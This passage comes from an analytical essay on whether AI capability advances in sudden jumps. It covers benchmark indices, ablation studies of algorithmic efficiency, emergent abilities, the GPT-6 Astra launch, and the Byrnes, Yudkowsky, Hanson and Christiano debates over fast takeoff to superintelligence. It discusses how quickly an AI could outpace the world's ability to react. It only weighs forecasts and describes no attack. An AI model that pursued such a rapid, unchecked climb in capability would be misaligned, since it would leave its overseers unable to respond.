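A broader measure shows a smaller jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. The best score from models without the new training was rising by about 6 points a year. The first reasoning model to lead the index, o1-mini, scored 136.6, up from 130.0 for the best model three months earlier. By AI Impacts' formula, that is a discontinuity of about ten months of progress at the earlier rate, though the score is uncertain and the discontinuity could be as small as three months.

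The larger effect was on the rate of progress. Epoch AI fits one trend line to reasoning models and another to all other models. When the preview of o1 appeared, the reasoning line was about 5 points higher. It has since risen by 14 points a year, 8 more than the older trend, so the faster pace added more in its first year than the initial jump did. Heavier spending and better data after 2024 may explain part of the faster pace.

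One of the largest jumps on the index came from a model with no well-known new idea behind it. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, about 13 points more than the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released that June. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led for much longer than any later model, and that o1 came second with just over three months. OpenAI never published the details of how it built GPT-4, but it said that the model was a transformer and that OpenAI had predicted parts of its performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Scaling can evidently produce a jump too, if one company scales up much more than its rivals.

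Reasoning models took about a year to reach a mass audience. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model in January 2025, so the method itself spread within four months. But most free ChatGPT users did not encounter one until GPT-5 arrived in August 2025. Sam Altman said then that fewer than 1% of free users had been using reasoning models on a given day.

### Measuring progress in algorithms

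Researchers usually compare such different ideas by how much computation each saves for the same performance. Hernandez and Brown measured this saving for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that by 2019, developers could match AlexNet's performance with 1/44 of the computation it had needed in 2012, so the requirement halved about every 15 months.

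The same paper describes earlier work by Katja Grace on chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. She found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that added up fairly smoothly over the years. She considered the figures optimistic, because people tend to measure progress where it has been fast.

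Researchers often estimate algorithmic progress in language models as a residual, the improvement left over after they account for computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to how economists estimate productivity. Suppose the best models improve as much as they normally would with 1,000 times more computation, but developers used only ten times more. The remaining factor of 100 counts as algorithmic progress, though it also includes the effects of better data and anything else that nobody measured.

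In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied a version of this method to hundreds of language models and estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. A later analysis argued that the figure might be about a tenth of that, because the developers with the best methods also tended to use the most computation. Neither estimate shows which ideas were responsible.

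### A few large changes or many small ones

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They replaced one component of a small modern transformer at a time with an older version, a method called ablation, and measured how much more computation the altered network needed to reach the same error. The components included the function inside each unit, the way the network represents word order, and the optimiser, which is the rule that uses measured errors to adjust the weights.

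Together with the move from the LSTM to the transformer, the separate gains came to a factor of 7.9, although the product of the individual results was 21.7. Improvements overlap, so combining the gains reported in separate papers will probably overestimate the total.

A factor of 7.9 is a very long way from 22,000. To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of different sizes, up to 29 million weights, and compared how quickly each kind improved with more computation. A transformer with four older components improved almost as fast as a modern one, so those components are worth about the same at any scale. The LSTM improved more slowly. The fitted curves are

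transformer: error = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: error = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

where C is the number of operations used in training, and 1.9 is the error that no model can avoid because text is never fully predictable.

The small difference between the exponents, 0.093 and 0.067, gives the transformer a large advantage as computation grows. According to these curves, an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ operations needs about 7 times as much computation as a transformer that makes the same error, and one trained with 10¹⁹ operations needs about 50 times as much. Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation nearly doubles this ratio, which reaches about 350 at 1.3 × 10²² operations, the paper's figure for 2023. If the curves also held for tiny networks, which the paper didn't test, they would cross at about 10¹³ operations, and the LSTM would do better below that point.

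The second-largest contribution was a change in how developers divide extra computation between network size and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers gave influential advice to use most of it for bigger networks. With ten times the computation, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. The older advice was wrong partly because it was based on tests of small models. If developers had really been following it, which is uncertain, the correction was worth a factor of about 3.7 by 2023.

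The study accounts for a gain of about 3,360 times, or nearly 12 doublings. The transformer contributed 8.5 of these and the rebalancing 1.9, which together make up 88% of the doublings. Everything else contributed 1.4. Reaching 22,000 would take another factor of 6.5, which may come from better data or from many small innovations that the study left out. Even if small changes explain all of that remainder, the two large ones would still account for about 72% of the doublings needed to reach 22,000.

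This is the best quantitative support for the view that single ideas matter a great deal, but it depends on a long extrapolation. By a common rule of thumb, the study's largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the 2023 compute budget is about 65,000 times larger. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% either way moves the total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, although the two large changes still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent far more effort on tuning large transformers than large LSTMs. One older optimiser long seemed much worse than the standard one for training transformers, until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. Better settings might also narrow the LSTM's deficit.

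Even the transformer's advantage looks smaller when converted into years of growth in computation. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the transformer's advantage at 2017 levels of computation, about 77-fold, was worth three years of growth, and its advantage in 2023 was worth about four. Another estimate in the paper equates the move to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, or about 20 months of growth. These are impressive results for single ideas, but they are much closer to AlexNet's 3.4 years than to the decades that "sudden" might suggest.

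### When the measure produces the jump

Some sudden jumps come from how researchers measure ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues described abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, that larger models had and small models seemed to lack completely. They suggested that scaling could produce new abilities that nobody could predict from smaller models.

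Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). In a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer, so a sum with one wrong digit scored the same as nonsense. When they used a measure that gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly.

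The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Suppose a task has ten steps, every step must succeed, and failures are independent. A system that is 80% reliable per step finishes 0.8¹⁰ of its attempts, or 11%. At 99% it finishes 90%. Now suppose that the chance of an error halves every year, and add a second task with 100 steps:

| Year | Errors per step | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
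| 0 | 20% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 10% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 94% | 53% |

Someone who watched only the last column would see nothing for two years and then a breakthrough, although the system improved at the same rate throughout. The word "mirage" is slightly misleading, because the breakthrough is real for an employer who needs all 100 steps done. Steady underlying progress makes the jump easier to predict but doesn't reduce its effect on people who need finished work. The example also assumes that the system never notices its mistakes. A system that learns to catch and fix them could improve much faster than the table shows.

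Later research partly revived the original claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance, even on measures that gave partial credit, until their pretraining error fell below a certain level. But *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that training small models on a task can show roughly when larger ones will start to succeed at it without that training. In the best case, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. Some thresholds therefore seem to be real, but at least some can be roughly predicted.

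The same effect can distort comparisons between today's models. For each benchmark in its index, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's overall capability to its expected score. On a steep curve, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. Suppose two models have capabilities of 162 and 166, and the midpoint of a benchmark's curve is at 164. If the curve is steep, they might score 12% and 88%. If it is a tenth as steep, they would score 45% and 55%.

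Limits on how long a model can work can also exaggerate the difference between models. On one of OpenAI's tests of finding ways to exploit recent software flaws, Astra scored 39% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. According to a footnote, Sol kept running into a limit of 300 turns. In a similar setup where it hit fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, which reduces Astra's lead from sevenfold to about threefold.

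The apparent size of a jump can depend just as much on the version of the test. By OpenAI's figures, Astra more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench, but Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 69% for Astra and 60% for Sol in its own implementation of the benchmark.

Whether algorithms appear to improve steadily can depend on the baseline they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each word. The efficiency advantage of these models over the LSTM grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers of the same size stays at a factor of two.

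### GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize called Astra's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 a step-function change in what leading models can do. If one new idea produced that improvement, it would be the strongest recent example of the sudden jump the argument predicts.

OpenAI has not credited Astra's performance to any single idea. In its announcement, the company attributes Astra to years of research and large bets across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions targeted training for professional work. According to Fried, OpenAI told reporters that Astra's training run was its largest ever, using more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) at its Stargate site in Texas. It was also the first in which other models played a significant part in supervising the training. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size.

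The most specific candidate for a new idea is the looped transformer, though its use in Astra is unconfirmed. Two days before the launch, The Information reported that Astra used one, and the newsletter Latent Space, which had early access, called it "lightly looped". Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, explains that an ordinary transformer passes text once through a stack of blocks, each with its own weights, while a looped one sends the result through the same blocks again. The small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, for example, uses its 22 blocks twice, so it performs 44 rounds of processing while storing the weights for 22. This saves memory but needs about as much computation as 44 separate blocks. The basic idea dates from 2018.

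OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in the company's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Those models could be running the same blocks twice, or they could be ordinary transformers with more blocks. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses some looping, but he gives most of the credit to better data and training recipes.

Published experiments support his caution. A September 2026 study compared looped and ordinary networks that used about the same computation per word, and estimated that looping reduced the training computation needed to reach a given error by 6.8% to 18%. In Gundlach and colleagues' terms, that is a gain of 1.07 to 1.22, far smaller than the transformer's. The gain could grow with scale. In an earlier experiment, the ordinary transformer did better at the smallest size, but a version with flexible looping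 matched or beat it at larger ones. Still, the gain would have to grow enormously to explain Astra's leap on its own.

Some evidence suggests that Astra can do more reasoning internally than earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which models must answer without writing out their reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 reached that level on only 4, and Astra was much better at tasks that require several steps in sequence. Looping should help with such tasks because it adds steps, but a larger or better-trained model could also improve at them. Only OpenAI could separate these explanations, because that would require training Astra again at the scale where it matters, but without the looping.

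Astra's standing on broader tests also looks much less like a break with the past.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 | 164 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 47 | 53 | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 55 | 62 | 62 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

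The Epoch scores come from Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Extending the trend for reasoning models from just before the launch gave a score of 165.3 on Astra's release date, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. Astra scored 166, which put it less than three weeks ahead of the trend. Even that is too precise, because Epoch refits the whole scale as new results come in. Fable 5.1's score, for example, had risen from 164 to 166 by late October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 had joined Astra in first place. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

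Artificial Analysis found that Astra was clearly better than Sol but not ahead of Fable 5.1. On a test of factual knowledge, Astra gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance in 51% of cases, compared with 92% for Sol. On projects that would take several weeks, its Elo rating was about 90 points higher than Sol's, which means its work should win about 63% of direct comparisons. On workplace tasks, its rating was about 45 points lower than Sol's. Astra's most distinctive advantage was its lower cost, as it matched Fable 5.1's overall score for about 40% of the cost.

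These figures also depend on the version of the index. At launch, Astra tied with Sol at 61 on version 4.1.1. Six days later Artificial Analysis reported that Astra led by 6 points, evidently on a revised set of tests. By November it listed Astra at 57. Scores can't be compared across versions, but in each of these versions Astra's gain over Sol is much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

Rivals soon matched Astra's most striking result. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon with nearly the same score on October 13, less than six weeks after Astra's release, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% in November. If Astra depended on a secret idea, other companies either found it very quickly or managed without it. Every model the page lists for October and November with a score on the test got either less than 6% or more than 97%. One of the low scorers, Inkling 2 Small, had solved 81.7% of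 the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A benchmark with a very steep curve produces this kind of split, and the squared efficiency score makes the curve steeper.

A breakthrough in adaptability might barely move broad indices, because they average many tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. But Astra also improved at roughly the usual pace on most of the other tests, which would be odd if poor adaptability had been limiting models' performance in general.

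## Could one new idea be enough to reach human level?

The largest changes in deep learning so far, such as the transformer, were each worth about three or four years of progress. Anyone who expects one more idea to bring AI to human level needs a reason to think it will be different. Steven Byrnes argues for this view in detail in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), basing his argument on the human brain.

### The brain as an existence proof

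The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks that they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and learns to see, speak, move and reason. People used the cortex to invent farming, computers and rockets, although life on the African savannah had not prepared them for any of these. They also get better at controlling an unfamiliar robot within hours, without any change to the brain's design. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as they did with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

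The instructions for building all this have to fit into the genome, which has only about 25,000 genes and also has to describe the rest of the body. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. He thinks language models work without this core by imitating an enormous amount of human text, and that further training will never make up for its absence.

Brains prove that some physical process can do what people do, but that process may not be simple, because the genome sets only a loose limit on how complex it could be. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. If only 1% of that described the learning algorithm, it would still be as much text as about ten novels, whereas a program that trains a basic language model takes a few hundred lines. That much text could describe one core idea or hundreds of separate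 tricks.

Critics also question whether the cortex is the part that matters. It may do much the same job as a language model, building a predictive model of the world, while deeper structures such as the basal ganglia, which help to choose actions, supply what language models lack. Human-level AI might then need only a few additions to a language model. Byrnes answers that AI researchers already know the brain's other tricks and use the ones that help, so the missing piece must be in the cortex. Nobody can settle this yet, because neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's six layers do, and simulations based on those theories are still toy models.

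### Little research and little hardware

In his boldest claim, Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive system of the new kind to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. Superintelligence here means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He expects this step to take between zero and two calendar years. By his estimate, the AI 2027 scenario assumes millions of person-years of research for the same step.

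Byrnes thinks the whole job is substantial, but that most of the work comes early, when the new method looks useless. Language models became useful quickly because human text is full of finished knowledge that they could copy. A brain-like system would have to build up its knowledge from nothing. For a long time, language models would be better at everything it could do, so it would attract little money or attention. By the time it did something new, it would already be using language and working out unfamiliar problems for itself. He argues that any obstacle to superintelligence would have blocked this earlier stage too, and that the remaining work would mostly be making the system bigger, running it faster and copying it.

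Byrnes also expects fast progress because he thinks the new kind of system would need little hardware. The transformer needed years of growth in computation before it led to ChatGPT, but he expects that researchers could train a human-level system of the new kind on something like one gaming graphics card. He expects training to take less than a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, which was about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would need less than about 2 × 10²².

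That figure rests on guesses about what neurons compute, and those guesses differ by factors of a thousand or more. One rough estimate puts the computation in a human lifetime at 3 × 10²³ operations. A training run of that size cost roughly $200,000 in 2025, and GPT-4's training used almost 70 times as many operations. Even if Byrnes is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the system would need as much computation as GPT-4 did in 2022, a small fraction of what the biggest companies now have. A new method might still be unable to use their chips well, but it probably wouldn't need more chips than they already have.

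However, plentiful hardware also makes crude versions of a method useful. A design a thousand times less efficient than the brain would be hopeless on a graphics card but might work in a data centre. Ryan Greenblatt, who answered Byrnes at length, expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use far more hardware to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. If he is right, today's data centres would shorten the wait after a discovery, but they would also make the first versions of the new method likely to be weak and expensive.

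### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

This argument predates language models. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated it on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving explosively.

Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution. He thought competence came mostly from a huge stock of knowledge and specialised tools, which many firms would build and sell to one another, so no small team could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought the basic design of a mind mattered far more. His main example was that human brains differ only a little from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. Hanson replied that this was a one-time gain from people's ability to pass on knowledge and add to it. If he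 is right, language models may already have much of that gain, since they learn from the written record.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in his essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that whoever can build an extremely powerful AI could have built a slightly worse one earlier, and that it would already have been very valuable. He gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

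In his point-by-point reply to the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepts that there is always a slightly worse version of a technology, but denies that 95% of the technology delivers even 10% of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but made almost no power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. A chain reaction shows how sharp such a threshold can be. If each split atom splits k others, the reaction changes by a factor of kⁿ after n rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, it shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size if k = 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if k = 1.001.

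Scott Alexander, who summarises both debates in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, could not find a threshold in AI like the one in a nuclear chain reaction. Atoms that fail to trigger others drop out of the reaction, but AI research doesn't decay in that way, and programmers were already using AI to do it slightly faster. He argues that after a long period of gradual progress, one needs a specific reason to expect a sudden jump soon.

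Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not scientific ability, so an easy change that would have made them good at technology could go unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful systems and would adopt such a change immediately. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before it remembers to set up a sales department.

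This is a good reason not to put much weight on the comparison with chimpanzees, but it assumes that the companies can see the improvement. If the improvement depends on a different design that performs worse at first, a company that keeps improving its current product could miss it, much as evolution did.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to test their disagreement, because both expected steady progress right up to the disputed moment. Three months later they did find a small bet, on whether AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky a little.

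Byrnes belongs on Yudkowsky's side, with one important difference that a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom brings out:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Yudkowsky historically stressed optimisation power, since an AI that can do AI research adds enormously to the effort. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to collapse as soon as people have the right method, before any AI can do much research by itself. He thinks self-improvement would only shorten a period of improvement that was already going to be short.

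### Objections to a sudden last step

Greenblatt mainly objects that a new method would arrive unfinished and that developers would combine it with language models, so capability would rise roughly along the old trend. Byrnes doubts that the combination would help. A language model trained on many examples of people saying something in a certain situation will start to produce it there too, while a person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means. Byrnes thinks that building reflexive copying into a brain-like system would interfere with understanding.

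Greenblatt points out that people learn by imitation too, and that engineers need only find some use for human data. His case seems stronger than Byrnes's, because Byrnes argues against only one way of mixing the two methods during training, and a new system could also consult a language model, as people do.

Byrnes could still reply that a hybrid that does no better than a language model hasn't yet done anything impressive by his standard, so the short last step hasn't begun. That makes his claim easier to defend but less dramatic, because the standard rises every time language models improve. In November 2026, for example, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If a new kind of AI had to do something language models couldn't before it counted as impressive, it would already be fairly close to superintelligence, and a short step from there would surprise people less.

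Another objection is that brains evolved gradually. This shows that a gradual path exists, but not that researchers will follow it. Evolution works by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm ought to consist of many separate improvements, and researchers who rediscovered some of them would get part of the benefit. But researchers may not find the improvements in the order evolution did. Engineers developed the steam engine through a long series of cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. One improvement might also provide most of the benefit.

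Even a simple core could take years to develop. Greenblatt says that someone could explain the core of modern language models in about 30 pages, yet the models still took many years of work. Volunteers speeding up the training of a small language model had at one point made it 15 times faster with 21 separate innovations, an average of about 14% each. Byrnes replies that neuroscientists have already written some 100,000 papers on how the brain works in detail. He thinks that once someone understood the outline, researchers could quickly make sense of these papers and copy whatever they needed. He also challenges his critics to name an obstacle that would let a system do impressive things but keep it from reaching superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work.

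Greenblatt names computational efficiency as a concrete candidate for the obstacle that Byrnes says he can't see. An early version might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain to match an expert. Language-model algorithms became an estimated 22,000 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023, and if algorithms in the new field improved at that rate, closing the gap would take between seven and eight years. It may take less time, because young methods often improve quickly and AI would now help with the research. Still, Byrnes has no comparable evidence for a figure as low as 30 person-years.

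The brain might also be general without having a general mechanism. A carpenter can build almost any piece of furniture with a saw, a drill and other tools that each do one narrow job. Supporters of a single core point out that people became good at physics, chemistry and programming without evolving a separate ability for each, but a good set of tools would explain that as well. Hanson concludes that finding the last tool would not put its inventor far ahead, unless that tool was extremely powerful by itself. His conclusion is less comforting if language models already supply most of the other tools, because those tools might be of little use without the missing one, and adding it could then raise ability suddenly.

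### What AlphaGo Zero showed

The board game Go comes up repeatedly in both debates. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned from human games before practising against themselves. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in October 2017, was given only the rules. It started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. After 36 hours it was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

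| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Crazy Stone (an earlier program) | about 1,900 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | about 4,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 |

The exact ratings come from *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) and the approximate ones from a chart by DeepMind (2017). On this scale, a player who is d points ahead should win a share of games equal to

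1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with a 200-point Elo lead wins about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 1,446 points over AlphaGo Lee means it would lose about one game in 4,000.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. DeepMind discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and got a stronger player. The program was also simpler than its predecessors, using one neural network instead of two, and it came from a single laboratory rather than a market of specialised suppliers. David Silver, who led the work, drew a similar lesson in Smithsonian's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, saying that algorithms had mattered much more than data or computation.

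Hanson was not impressed by AlphaGo Zero, which he saw as one more simple general tool that beat people at certain tasks. Computer scientists had long had such tools, such as those for sorting a list. Most useful software still combined many tools in complicated ways, and he saw no sign that this was about to change.

Yudkowsky was right that a better algorithm can make a vast stock of human expertise unnecessary. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days, whereas nobody can practise running a hospital millions of times in a few days. Yudkowsky concedes that Go is a closed system, but adds that people still needed centuries to learn what the program learned in days.

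Byrnes illustrates his short last step with AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's method to other games. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but making it strongly superhuman then takes hardly any more research. The AlphaGo Zero paper has 17 authors, and two years passed between AlphaGo's first win over a professional and AlphaGo Zero. That makes roughly 34 person-years for a single game, which is close to the top of Byrnes's range.

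Greenblatt looked at how much extra computation the step took. He places a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median Go player, the best human at about 4.5, and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5. The program therefore has to climb 5.5 standard deviations. If it gains g of them from each tenfold increase in computation, the increase it needs is

10^(5.5/g)

Greenblatt estimates that g was between 2 and 4 for AlphaGo Zero, which gives a factor of about 560 at the low value and 24 at the high one. His own rounded range is 30 to 300. The high value of g comes from a single training run. Between hours 15 and 40, the program went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human to slightly better than the best, while the computation used less than tripled. He thinks such a run makes progress look too easy, because the final version used a bigger network and trained for much longer.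 For AI systems in general, he expects g to be only about 1.2 near the level of top humans, which would make the factor around 38,000.

A 30- to 300-fold increase in computation can support either side, depending on whether the question is about ideas or time. Byrnes cares about ideas, and DeepMind mostly had to let its program keep training to get from skilled to superhuman play. Greenblatt cares about how long the world would have to react. The computation behind notable models has recently grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase takes a little over two years and a 300-fold increase about four.

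How soon a new method could go from skilled to superhuman depends on how many chips it needs when it first works. If it reaches the level of a skilled person on ten chips, a 300-fold increase takes 3,000. OpenAI used more than 100,000 to train GPT-6 Astra, so the step to superhuman could follow within weeks. If the method needs all 100,000 chips to reach a skilled level, the same increase would take 30 million, and somebody would have to build them first or find a more efficient algorithm. Byrnes's argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that a brain-like system should run on a gaming card.

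Go programs took many years to improve from weak amateur to professional level, and the sudden improvement came at the end. Byrnes accepts this and compares today's language models to the older Go programs. Greenblatt replies that, in that case, language models would automate a large share of human work before the new method overtook them, and that overtaking them would take a year or two and enormous amounts of computation. Byrnes calls his analogy imperfect. It supports rapid progress at the end better than it supports his scenario, in which a small group surprises a world much like today's.

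### How often technologies have jumped

One case can't show how common such jumps are. AI Impacts looked for them across the history of technology, from pyramids to superconductors. Its researchers collected developments that sounded sudden, partly by offering a bounty for suggestions, and chose measures for which they could find data. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas. They then calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate each new record represented.

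*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that clearly delivered more than a century's worth of progress: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a giant German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones. Another five events clearly delivered between ten and a hundred years' worth. The researchers measured dozens of other jumps, but Grace could not be sure of them because the earlier trends were too unclear.

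On average, each trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump worth more than a century of progress. That adds up to about 2.5% over 25 years, the longest wait in Byrnes's guess. The base rate is higher when measured by share of progress. Because the jumps were so large, they accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

For human-level AI, the 14% figure is more useful than the yearly rate, because it estimates roughly how likely it is that a technology that has reached a particular level crossed it in a jump. The yearly rate measures how often a jump occurs anywhere along a trend. Both are loose upper limits, because the researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps.

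Neither figure covers smaller jumps, such as an idea that brought human-level AI forward by a few years. The history of deep learning is a better guide to jumps of that size, which have been fairly common.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. That rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation. Reasoning models fit this pattern, bringing a modest jump and then a steeper trend.

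### Heavy investment and neglected ideas

AI now attracts far more money than most of the technologies in the study did before they jumped. Christiano thinks this matters a great deal. In his view, AlphaGo came as a surprise because few people had been trying hard to build Go programs, so nobody had taken the intermediate steps. He expects fewer such surprises as spending rises.

AI Impacts' data gives him some support. The researchers separated features, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to the purpose of the work, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had two such jumps in total, and neither was large. Engineers worked hard to improve chess programs, particle accelerators and long-distance communications, and all three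 advanced without any jump of ten years.

Several of the big jumps came from projects that hardly anyone else wanted to attempt. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. The Paris gun was inaccurate, fired small shells, and was meant mainly to frighten people. AI companies compete on general usefulness, so this part of the record suggests a rate below 14% for them. But six trends is a small sample, and Grace lists the effect of effort among the questions her team had not answered.

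Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and this spending made the jump possible rather than making progress more gradual. Physicists had only just discovered fission, and by the time they understood what it could do, it was already worth an enormous effort. High-temperature superconductors followed a similar course. The discovery of a surprising new material in 1986 set off a race, and the big jump came a year later. Investment seems to smooth progress within a known method, but it can't make progress gradual towards a phenomenon that nobody knows about. Byrnes in effect claims that the cortex contains such a phenomenon.

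He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where large profits are at stake, but offers a few counterexamples: wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase and the bat show that a simple improvement can go unnoticed for decades. But few engineers were looking for either, and neither created a major new capability.

Bitcoin is a better example. Yudkowsky asks which earlier cryptocurrency had 95% of the ideas and 10% of the transactions, and there wasn't one. Yet the effects of this sudden idea were gradual. Bitcoin was still small and hard to use in 2010, and became a big business only over the following decade. Chain reactions fit Byrnes's case best, though he calls them only an arguable example because they first required advances in physics. He thinks brain-like AI may also require a missing piece of understanding.

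Nearly all the investment in AI goes into language models, but Byrnes expects the new method to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results. If he is right, Christiano's argument applies to language models but much less to whatever replaces them. But Byrnes also says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns, so the idea he expects has hardly been neglected, unlike the wheeled suitcase.

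Even if a new approach replaces language models, AI's abilities could still improve gradually. New technologies often start out worse than the ones they replace, and people begin to use them when they become slightly better. Early cars owed nothing to horse-breeding, but they were only a little better than horses. In AI, neural networks began to replace older, hand-designed translation systems in 2014 and overtook them within a few years. The method changed completely, but users saw translations improve over several years. Human-level AI would arrive suddenly only if the new method stayed behind language models until it was almost finished, then passed them by a wide margin before anyone could use a weaker version.

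## Can the date of a breakthrough be forecast?

If human-level AI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, its date depends on when someone has that idea. The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic argument that nobody can predict such advances, in response to Marxists and others who claimed to know where history was heading. As an article in Mises Wire summarizes it, the growth of knowledge influences history, nobody can predict that growth by rational methods, and so nobody can predict the course of history.

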